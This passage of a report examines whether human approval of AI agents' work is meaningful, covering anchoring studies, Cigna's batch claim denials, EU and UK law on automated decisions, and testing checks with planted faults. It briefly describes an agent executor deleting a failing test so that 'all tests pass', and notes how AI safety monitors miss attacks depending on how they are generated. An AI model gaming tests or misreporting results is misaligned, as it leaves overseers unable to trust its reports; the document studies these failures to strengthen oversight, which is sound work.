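By this time, other work may depend on the change. One agent has added a column to the customer database, another has rewritten the help pages, and the support staff have a script for unlocking accounts. The colleague can still refuse, but no longer cheaply. If a change is faulty with probability *p*, a fault would cost *L* and refusal would cost *R*, refusing makes sense when:

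*p* > *R* ÷ *L*

Suppose a fault would cost the shop $20,000. Before any other work depends on the change, sending it back costs $200, so a 1% chance of a fault is enough to justify refusing it. Once the dependent work is finished, undoing everything costs $4,000, and refusal is justified only if the chance of a fault is at least 20%. In the earlier example, an unexplained edit to the login code meant a 19% chance of a fault. That would justify refusing the change before the dependent work began but not after it was finished, even though the chance of a fault is the same.

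TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, uses the term "commit distance" for how far a consequence can travel while someone can still interrupt it. A coding agent can work for hundreds of steps on a separate branch without affecting customers, while a purchasing agent can spend money within four steps. If a company holds back dependent work until somebody approves a change, the change stays easy to reject, but the company loses some of the speed that agents offer.

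### Five conditions for an approval to matter

An approver needs independent information, competence, time, the authority to refuse and a workable alternative. If any one of these is missing, the approval may be in name only.

Independent information comes from somewhere other than the agents whose work is in question. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that verification must compare the observed state with the objective, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is not enough. In the shop, the diff is independent information, but the summary isn't and the pass may not be. The colleague also needs the original request and a working copy of the login page. They could then enter six wrong passwords, clear the browser's data and try again.

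Competence means knowing enough to recognise a fault the machine missed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly and very experienced readers 45.5%.

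*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience gave better protection. When the AI reported false findings, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Expertise probably helps, but the study had only nine readers, and a company can't rely on expertise alone. The shop's colleague also needs to know specific facts, such as that visitors can erase what their browsers store and that the app has its own login.

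In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts gave their own first estimate slightly more weight than the AI's, but the AI's influence appeared to grow under time pressure. A colleague with 40 changes to approve in a day, on top of other work, will have to skim most of them.

The colleague has authority over a change only if their refusal stops it. If the developer can ask somebody else to approve it, the refusal only delays the merge by a few minutes. Zhu and Cai similarly warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A recommendation can also make people less willing to use the authority they have. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites research on bail decisions in which recommendations changed judges' attitudes to risk. In the shop, when a change is marked "ready to approve", the colleague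 has to explain a refusal but not an approval.

The approver also needs a workable alternative to approving. If the colleague refuses the change, the login page still allows unlimited guesses. A flawed lockout may be better than none, so the colleague could reasonably approve it despite serious doubts. The colleague can realistically refuse if the shop can limit login attempts another way, perhaps through its web host, while the agents repair the code.

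A pipeline can meet each condition most of the time and still produce many nominal approvals. If each of the five conditions holds for 80% of approvals, independently of the others, all five hold for only 33% (0.8⁵). The share would be higher if failures tend to coincide, for example because a rushed colleague also looks at less evidence.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One way to keep a person's opinion independent is to ask for it before showing them the machine's answer. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Experiments have found that the order matters, but that judging first often does little to improve accuracy.

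In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group used it from the start, and the other consulted it only after answering alone.

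Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied eight professionals who mark brief sleep disturbances in overnight recordings. In some sessions, the professionals worked with AI suggestions from the start. In others, they used the suggestions to check a recording they had already marked by hand.

| Experiment and measure | AI first | Person first |
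|---|---|---|
| Fogliato: AI-flagged findings that radiologists accepted | 71% | 65% |
| Fogliato: accuracy overall | 91% | 90% |
| Fogliato: accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Fogliato: accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Fogliato: average time per X-ray | 189 s | 191 s |
| Everett: average score | 85% | 82% |
| Everett: average time per case | 631 s | 688 s |
| Kraft: median time, AI without explanations | 18 min | 38 min |
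| Kraft: median time, AI with explanations | 36 min | 66 min |

The rows that separate right from wrong AI answers cover only the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

Fogliato and colleagues found a modest anchoring effect, mostly on less serious findings. For critical findings, the two groups accepted almost the same share of the AI's flags (67% and 65%). Overall accuracy hardly changed because anchoring helps when the AI is right. Taken at face value, the results imply that showing the AI's answer first raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when the AI was wrong. Showing it first would therefore improve accuracy overall if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. This AI was right 94% of the time across all findings.

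But overall accuracy is a poor guide for the shop, because the colleague is there mainly to catch faults the judge missed. The row in which the AI was wrong therefore matters most. Judging first did four points better there, but the sample was small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

The radiologists seldom changed a diagnosis once they had made it. They revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and even when the AI disagreed with them, they revised only about 5%. Asking people to judge first can therefore make the AI's answer a formality, so that they ignore its good advice as well as its bad.

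The doctors in Everett's trial scored 75% without AI and significantly better with it, whether they used the AI first or judged the case first. The two groups did not differ significantly overall, but those who used the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The difference in time was not significant either. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, however, judging first took significantly longer, by 92 seconds per case.

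In the trial, the model also anchored on the doctor's answers. When those answers were in its context, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen any of them. This happened even though the researchers had told the model to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers. A company that collects a person's first judgement should therefore keep it out of the judge's context until the judge has given its own verdict.

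In Kraft's experiment, judging first reduced undercounting by about 24 percentage points but took almost twice as long. It had no significant effect on how accurately people marked individual events. Each condition used a different patient's recording, so the recordings may explain part of the difference in counts. Six of the eight participants preferred to have the AI's help from the start. One of them finished a session in five minutes by checking only the events the AI suggested.

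Order had a clearer effect when people saw both an AI summary and the evidence it summarised. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of four products. The summary moved people's ratings by an estimated 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they saw it before the reviews, and by 0.4 points when they saw it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. In about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved their ratings more.

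The researchers rewrote the summaries to be strongly positive or negative, so more balanced ones would probably have less influence. Still, the shop could easily put the original request and the diff above the executor's summary.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that judging first can improve people's reliance on AI without necessarily helping them recognise when the AI's answer is better than their own. Their own confidence may also mislead them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds that people would switch to the AI's answer by 42%. The analysis accounted for whether each answer was right, so confident people did not keep their answers merely because they were right more often.

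Seeing the evidence before the AI's answer may not make people better at judging alone later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) compared people who saw the AI's answer first while practising checking health claims with people who saw the evidence first. About eight days later, the evidence-first group did no better on new claims without AI, and may have done slightly worse. But the AI's answers during practice were all correct, so the experiment did not test whether people learned to resist wrong ones.

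### A tool that records the human judgement first

Paige Prostate is software that looks for cancer in digitised slides of prostate tissue. According to TinyFish, it shows its finding only after the pathologist has classified the slide as cancer, no cancer or "defer" and recorded that choice. Without the record, a busy hospital could drop the pathologist's initial classification and nobody would notice.

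The US FDA evaluated a study in which 16 pathologists each assessed 527 slides, 171 of them with cancer, both with and without AI software. The software improved cancer detection by 7.3% and did not affect how they read the benign slides, according to RAPS's *FDA OKs new pathology AI software, launches AI-enabled device database*. This is good evidence for the software, but it doesn't show that pathologists should assess a slide before seeing the software's finding, because no group in the study saw the finding first.

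The shop could copy this procedure and limit the extra work by using it only for its riskier changes, those that affect logins, payments or customer data. The colleague would try the new login page, record whether it does what the developer asked, and only then open the summary and the judge's verdict. If the colleague has written "the lock disappears when I clear my browser" and the verdict is "ready to approve", somebody has to resolve the disagreement.

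### The Cigna claims reviews

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes a well-documented case in which approval may have been nominal. The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether the diagnosis on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for the test or treatment. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor to be denied. PxDx was a rule-based system, not a team of agents.

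The doctors signed denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the investigation. That amounts to about 100 hours of work. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

The 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, so doctors did not necessarily look at each claim for that long. Nobody can read a patient's file in that time, and the reporters found that the doctors did not open the files. The doctors were qualified to judge whether a treatment was necessary, and their signatures were formally required, but they lacked time and had no information beyond the mismatch that the system had already found. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so few mistakes would have come back to the doctors.

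Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company described PxDx as a way to speed up payment for routine procedures, and later added that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. That answers the charge that PxDx kept patients from being treated, but a patient whose claim was wrongly denied could still be billed. Cigna could also argue that a doctor has little to add when two codes plainly don't match. If so, the denials were automated decisions that a doctor signed, and the signature did not protect against errors in the list.

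Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage the court had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide whether the reviews were unlawful.

### Blame without control

If the shop's faulty lockout goes live and attackers break into accounts, the records will show which colleague approved it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. A person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technical system and the organisation behind it.

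One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light went out when the system sent the command to close the valve, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators believed it had closed, and they received much of the blame. An approver who reads "all tests pass" after the executor has deleted the failing test is in a similar position.

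Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply the argument to agents. They warn that a person at the end of a long chain of delegation may keep "nominal authority" over decisions but have no moral connection to the result. They also warn against putting experts into such chains "merely to absorb liability". They argue that part of the problem is people's zone of indifference, the range of requests they accept without scrutiny. Agents have one too, so a small misreading can pass from agent to agent unquestioned.

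They propose interfaces that let routine actions through but require a written justification or manual work when the system is uncertain or the situation is unexpected. This could restore some human attention in those cases, but the system has to detect when it is uncertain. A judge that passes the shop's faulty lockout with high confidence would not trigger the extra step.

Defenders of formal approval can reply that a named signatory still creates accountability, even if that person has limited control. Customers and investigators can question the signatory, who therefore has a reason to ask for better evidence. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the opposite danger, an "accountability vacuum" in which a chain is so long that nobody answers for the outcome. The Cigna case partly supports this reply. Because doctors had to sign the denials, records showed how many each doctor had signed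 and how quickly, and these records exposed the practice.

The reply is weaker where it relies on the fear of blame. Blame can make a careless approver more careful, but it can't give a careful one more time or restore evidence that a subagent has discarded. Approvers who can't check the work properly can protect themselves only by refusing everything or quitting. Their signature may also reassure the company so much that it doesn't fix the real fault.

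Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" in long delegation chains, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. In practice, the company that runs the agent would probably have to bear that liability. The agents would also keep a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, so investigators could trace a failure past the last person who signed.

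The shop could likewise ask people to sign only for what they control. The colleague would sign a statement such as "I entered six wrong passwords on the website and in the app, and both locked the account." The manager would sign for deciding how many changes the colleague must approve each day and what information comes with them.

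## What the law counts as human involvement

European data protection law restricts important decisions about people that machines make alone. A company may be able to avoid the restriction by having a person take part, for example by signing the decision, so courts and regulators have to decide how much that person must do.

These rules cover decisions about people, which normally don't include approving a change to a login page. But suppose the online shop also lets some customers pay in instalments and uses agents to decide who qualifies. One agent collects an applicant's payment history, the executor recommends whether to approve the applicant, a judge marks the recommendation as sound or unsound, and an employee then clicks "confirm".

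### A credit score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

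The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman, referred to as OQ, a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

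The CJEU identified three conditions that must all hold before Article 22 applies. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

The court interpreted "decision" broadly, partly because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It concluded that a calculated probability of repayment can also be a decision. The second condition was easily met, since SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone.

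For the third condition, the court relied on a German court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly before anyone at the bank acted. The court held that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, calculating it is itself the automated decision, even though the bank gives the final answer.

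The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it didn't have the information. Companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them and calling the score a preparatory step. Under the judgment, this kind of scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies. The German court doubted that German law provided a valid one, because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

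The result depends heavily on the facts. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the score counted as a decision because of the finding about how lenders used it. If lenders treated the same score as one factor among many, it might not count as a decision.

### Could a judge agent's verdict be the decision?

The SCHUFA judgment concerned a credit score. Applying it to a judge agent is an analogy and not settled law.

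The analogy is closest when the employee refuses nearly every application for which the judge has marked a refusal as sound. The verdict then plays a determining role, and the employee's click may count for little as human involvement. Calling the verdict "advice" or "quality control" probably wouldn't help the shop, since the CJEU disregarded a similar label in SCHUFA's case.

But the score evaluated a person, whereas the judge evaluates another agent's work, so a court might treat the executor's recommendation as the decision and the judge's verdict as a check on it. This would make little difference to the customer, because software would have determined the outcome either way.

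SCHUFA and the lender were also separate organisations, so neither would have had to give OQ a full explanation. If the shop runs all its own agents, the customer can ask the shop for an explanation. The court's concern would apply more strongly if an outside supplier ran the judge and kept its criteria secret. But the court treated SCHUFA as a controller, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A supplier that only follows the shop's instructions would have a different legal position.

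How often the employee follows the judge is also ambiguous evidence. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 refusals as sound, but only 980 are. An employee who examines every file and makes no mistakes will confirm 980. An employee who confirms every file without reading it will confirm all 1,000. Both follow the judge "in almost all cases", but only the first protects the 20 customers who deserved a different answer. A court would have to look at those 20 cases to tell the two employees apart.

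The financial risk can be large. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

### What overseers must be able to do under the EU AI Act

Article 22 applies to individual decisions, while the EU AI Act regulates how companies design the systems that make or support those decisions. The Act's rule on human oversight, Article 14, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The shop's instalment system could therefore fall under Article 14, but the agents that edit its login page probably would not.

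*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Providers must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

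Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, a rule that resembles the separation of duties in accounting. Both verifiers must be human, so a second agent would not satisfy the rule. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

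For other high-risk systems, it is unclear how good the oversight has to be. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to set standards for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough, and that testing for compliance will be complex. A company could give its overseers a course on automation bias, but knowing about the bias may not change what they do. In an earlier experiment, programmers missed most of the hidden faults even though they knew that the supplied checks covered only basic functions.

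Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause automation bias. For example, the shop's supplier might include a warning about automation bias in its manual, while the shop gives its employee 400 applications to confirm in a day.

Article 14 also has no specific rule for pipelines that judge their own work. It doesn't specify whether a judge may share a model with the executor, or whether an overseer may rely on a summary that the agents wrote. The shop could give its employee a stop button and a screen that shows only the judge's verdict, and argue that the employee can override any decision. A regulator could reply that nobody can detect an anomaly or interpret a verdict without seeing the applicant's payment history. The regulator's reading seems closer to the article's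 purpose, but the text doesn't settle the question.

If the executor and the judge together form one high-risk system, the overseer must understand the limitations of both. Those limitations would reasonably include the judge's tendency to miss the same faults as the executor. A company that has never measured this tendency can't explain it to the overseer.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for systems on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Credit assessment is on that list. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, Leaseurope gives the new date as August 2, 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

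### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The change took full effect on February 5, 2026.

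Under the same Act's weaker test for the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives a human no opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. The shop's "confirm" button might pass that test if it came with a "reject" button, even if the employee never used it. The contrast suggests that "meaningful involvement" requires more than an opportunity to intervene.

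Failing the UK's ordinary test for meaningful human involvement has milder consequences than in the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A British company can generally let software make significant decisions alone if the company informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as information about health. Ministers can also define by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

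The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists five things the person involved should do or have. The right-hand column is an interpretation of how these apply to the shop, since the guidance does not discuss judge agents.

| What the ICO expects of the person | How the instalment pipeline could fall short |
|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome | The agents have already sent the refusal |
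| Is able to influence the outcome | The screen offers only "confirm" |
| Has the discretion and authority to change the decision | Company policy is to follow the judge |
| Has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | The employee doesn't know that the judge and the executor share a model |
| Takes the relevant data and factors into account | The employee sees only the executor's summary |

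These criteria overlap with the previous section's five conditions for an effective approval, but they don't expressly require enough time for review or information from outside the pipeline. An employee who reads data that an agent has selected might satisfy the last criterion without seeing the payment that the agent left out.

The ICO expects the person to apply the criteria to every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, since that happens long before the system decides anyone's case. The guidance also advises companies to record what the person did.

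### "Decision support" that was really automated

The ICO compared these principles with how employers use automated recruitment tools in practice. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the evidence indicated that the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

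In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. One recruitment process can therefore include both solely automated decisions and decisions with human involvement, and the rejected candidates are the least likely to have had a real review.

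The same could happen at the shop. Suppose 1,000 customers apply, and the agents recommend accepting 700 and refusing 300. If the employee studies the 700 to avoid lending to people who won't pay, but confirms the 300 refusals at a glance, the ICO's reasoning suggests that all 300 refusals are solely automated. An average review time across all 1,000 applications would hide how briefly the employee looked at the refusals.

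Companies' own descriptions of their oversight are therefore weak evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% reported checking automated outputs and 2% reported no oversight. In another government survey, 1% of UK businesses reported automated decision-making. The ICO notes that many organisations instead classify their systems as "decision support", which it takes as a sign that many systems keep some human involvement. However, its own recruitment findings show that the label can be wrong.

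In October 2026 the ICO also asked for evidence about how businesses control AI agents, and its director of technology regulation said that their autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* The guidance on meaningful involvement is still useful mainly as a sign of the regulator's thinking. It was a consultation draft, and the ICO plans to use it in preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

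### The Singapore Consensus on agents

Involving a person in every action is harder with agents, because one task can require hundreds of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The tenth, on human oversight, starts from the premise that people can't approve each action in long and complex chains. The report is a scientific consensus and has no legal force.

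Under the principle, people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, they can monitor the agents, review actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. If an agent proves reliable, its operator can relax the approval requirements. Bengio and colleagues also cite Singapore's framework for agents, under which organisations should define checkpoints for human approval. The framework lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

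The ICO demands human involvement in every decision about a person, but a single decision can involve many actions. The shop's agents might take 200 actions to assess one application. The employee can leave the database queries to software and still examine the final answer, which would fit both the principle and the ICO's test. Replacing individual reviews with batch reviews or spot checks would fit the principle but not the ICO's test. UK law may still allow that, but the shop would have to treat the unchecked decisions as automated and provide the safeguards.

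The principle also depends on good evidence of reliability. If an agent earns more freedom because a judge keeps passing its work, and the judge misses the same faults as the agent, the agent's record will overstate its reliability. Another of the report's principles addresses part of this problem by requiring continuous monitoring that runs independently of the agent and doesn't rely on the agent's own reports. That would rule out relying on the executor's summary, but a separate monitor can still run on the same model as the executor. The report also acknowledges that AI companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so their staff may struggle to verify the oversight system itself.

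### Do oversight rules protect people or the system?

Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the checking that the policies require. Second, by relying on that checking, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. A government agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and its supplier can shift the blame to that official.

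The argument concerns governments, but it also applies to the shop. Without an employee in the process, the shop might have to prove that its agents assess customers fairly. Adding one would let it tell customers that a person makes every decision. That would make the system easier to defend, but not much safer if the employee corrects very few mistakes.

The experiments on permission prompts found that the prompts were a poor safeguard, but that they stopped some harmful actions and worked better with better information. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in arguing that there is no evidence that human oversight works.

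There is also a good case for keeping the rules. The ICO could challenge the employers' claims about decision support because the law distinguishes real human involvement from a token gesture. Without that distinction, a company could count any click as a human decision. Article 22 mattered in the SCHUFA case because it carries a right to meaningful information about how an automated decision was made, which OQ could not get from the company.

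Human intervention can also bring in facts that no agent has. A customer who was refused instalments might know that the missed payment on file belongs to someone with the same name. An employee who hears the complaint then has independent information and a specific reason to doubt the verdict. But this protects only the people who complain, and Cigna expected few of its patients to do so.

Green's alternative still allows human oversight but changes who has to prove that it works. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show that empirical evidence supports its plan for human oversight. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process. Doing this for every minor tool would be slow and expensive, and private companies have no obvious equivalent of democratic approval.

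Regulators could adopt the requirement for evidence separately. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how to test it, and the ICO's records would show that a person took part, but not whether that person caught mistakes. Before the agents assessed their first customer, a regulator applying Green's standard to the shop would want to know how many wrong refusals the employee catches.

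## Measuring whether a check works

Company records normally show how often people approve the agents' work, but not how many faults they catch. Suppose the colleague at the online shop approves 980 of 1,000 changes. That 98% approval rate could mean that only 20 changes were faulty and the colleague caught them all. It could also mean that 100 were faulty and the colleague rejected 20 changes at random, which would catch about two faults and let about 98 through.

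*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that build, defend and test software, suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong. A reviewer who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors is not reviewing. But similar rates don't prove that the reviewer is catching the errors. If 10% of changes are faulty, a reviewer who rejects 10% at random overrides the machine as often as a perfect reviewer would. The company also needs some other way to find out how often the machine is wrong.

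### Outcomes with and without the check

The quantity that matters is the number of bad outcomes that the check prevents:

prevented = *B*_without − *B*_with

Here *B*_without is the number of bad outcomes without the check, and *B*_with is the number for the same amount of work with the check. In the earlier example, the stronger judge stops 80 of the 100 faulty changes, so it prevents 80 bad outcomes if everyone works as before.

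But people and agents may work less carefully when they expect somebody else to check. Suppose 5% of the shop's changes are faulty when nobody reviews them, and 8% when the developers know that the colleague will. If the colleague catches 40% of the faults, 48 of 1,000 changes still go live with a fault, compared with 50 without review. Testing the colleague alone would show the 40% catch rate, but not that the review keeps only two more faulty changes per 1,000 from going live than no review at all.

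The most direct test is an experiment in which the shop merges randomly chosen low-risk changes without the colleague's review, reviews the rest as usual, and looks equally hard for faults in both groups. This would take a while, because the shop would need about 2,300 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in faulty changes from 2% to 1%. The shop also couldn't responsibly skip review for changes to logins or payments, where knowing whether review works matters most.

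### What the survey of 86 systems found

TinyFish cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied on human verification, and adds that none of them compared outcomes with and without the review. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which reports the survey, supports less than TinyFish claims.

The 86 systems were those in production or pilot use, but only 31 practitioners answered the question behind the 74%, so the figure represents about 23 systems. Even if those 31 had been a random sample, the true share could be between 57% and 86%. They were not, since many respondents came through the researchers' professional networks and events. The question asked which methods gave people confidence in their system's output. The human methods listed included expert review, crowdsourced ratings and red teaming, in which people try to make a system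 fail, so a team could probably count towards the 74% without anyone approving individual outputs.

Pan and colleagues asked teams whether they had compared their agent with a non-agent alternative, such as existing software or human workers, and 39% had. They report nothing about outcomes with and without human review, so their survey does not support the claim that no team measured the difference.

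Some of the 20 teams the researchers interviewed had part of what they would need to measure whether their checks work. In two of them, one automating insurance claims and the other assisting cloud engineers, a model judge scores its confidence in each response and sends the low-confidence ones to experts, who also receive a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, the teams would not learn about faults in the responses that the judge passed with confidence.

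### Planting faults

A check's miss rate is easier to measure than its full effect, because the company can supply the faults itself. The shop would take faults its pipeline has produced, such as a counter stored in the visitor's browser, and put each into an otherwise sound change. It would send these changes through the normal queue without telling the colleague which they are, then count how many planted faults get through and how many sound changes the check blocks. Someone who knows about the test has to remove every planted fault before it reaches customers.

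*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes running this test from end to end to measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Testing both together matters because less than 0.01% of agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review, and reviewers can't catch a flaw that the monitors never pass on. According to the paper, nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers who work behind these monitors. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers did show people planted dangerous commands, but they were answering permission prompts, not investigating alerts.

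Planted faults can show which kind of check suits a task. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), researchers planted 553 faults in research claims that came with recorded evidence. A fixed program that checked the claims against the evidence found all 553. A model judge with the same evidence found 62%, and one with a calculator found 58%. The program had an advantage because the faults could be detected by following rules. The judges were also inconsistent. The one without a calculator gave the same verdict in all five runs on 396 of 504 sets of evidence, and the one with a calculator did so on only 259. A single run of a judge can therefore give a misleading miss rate.

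A good test also separates faults the reviewer never looked for from faults it looked at but failed to recognise. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check AI drafts against companies' financial statements, using a tool that revealed one line at a time. The model caught about a third of the planted errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. It recognised the error whenever it looked at the right line, so this reviewer would benefit from more time but not from better training in spotting errors. It also checked more lines when told that errors were more common. If people behave similarly, a test in which half the changes are faulty will make a check look more careful than it is in normal use.

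The same method works on automated tests. The operator in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) recreated failures in the software and confirmed that the matching tests then failed, explaining, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." The online shop could temporarily remove the account lock and run its tests. If the tests still pass, they don't check the lock.

The result depends heavily on how the faults are made. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the attacks were generated. If the shop asks a model to invent faults, it may get the kinds that models easily recognise.

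### Reviewing a random sample blind

Planted faults test a check only against the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant. To find other kinds, the shop can give a random sample of changes that passed the check to a second reviewer, who records an opinion before seeing the judge's verdict or the colleague's, and then compares it with theirs.

Such a sample has to be large when faults are rare. In the earlier example, the stronger judge passed 875 changes, of which 20 were faulty. A random 100 of these would contain two or three faults on average, and about one sample in eleven would contain none. The second reviewer will also miss some faults, so the number found is a minimum.

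Reviewers may disagree about what counts as a fault. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which compares ways of overseeing clinical AI, hides from its annotators which system made a decision and which form of oversight it received. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.28 on whether there was an error and 0.04 on whether the decision was unacceptable. This measure can be low when most ratings are the same, but these scores are low enough to cast doubt on any miss rate based on one annotator's opinion. A company can at least measure this disagreement by having two people label the same items.

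### Comparing verdicts with known answers

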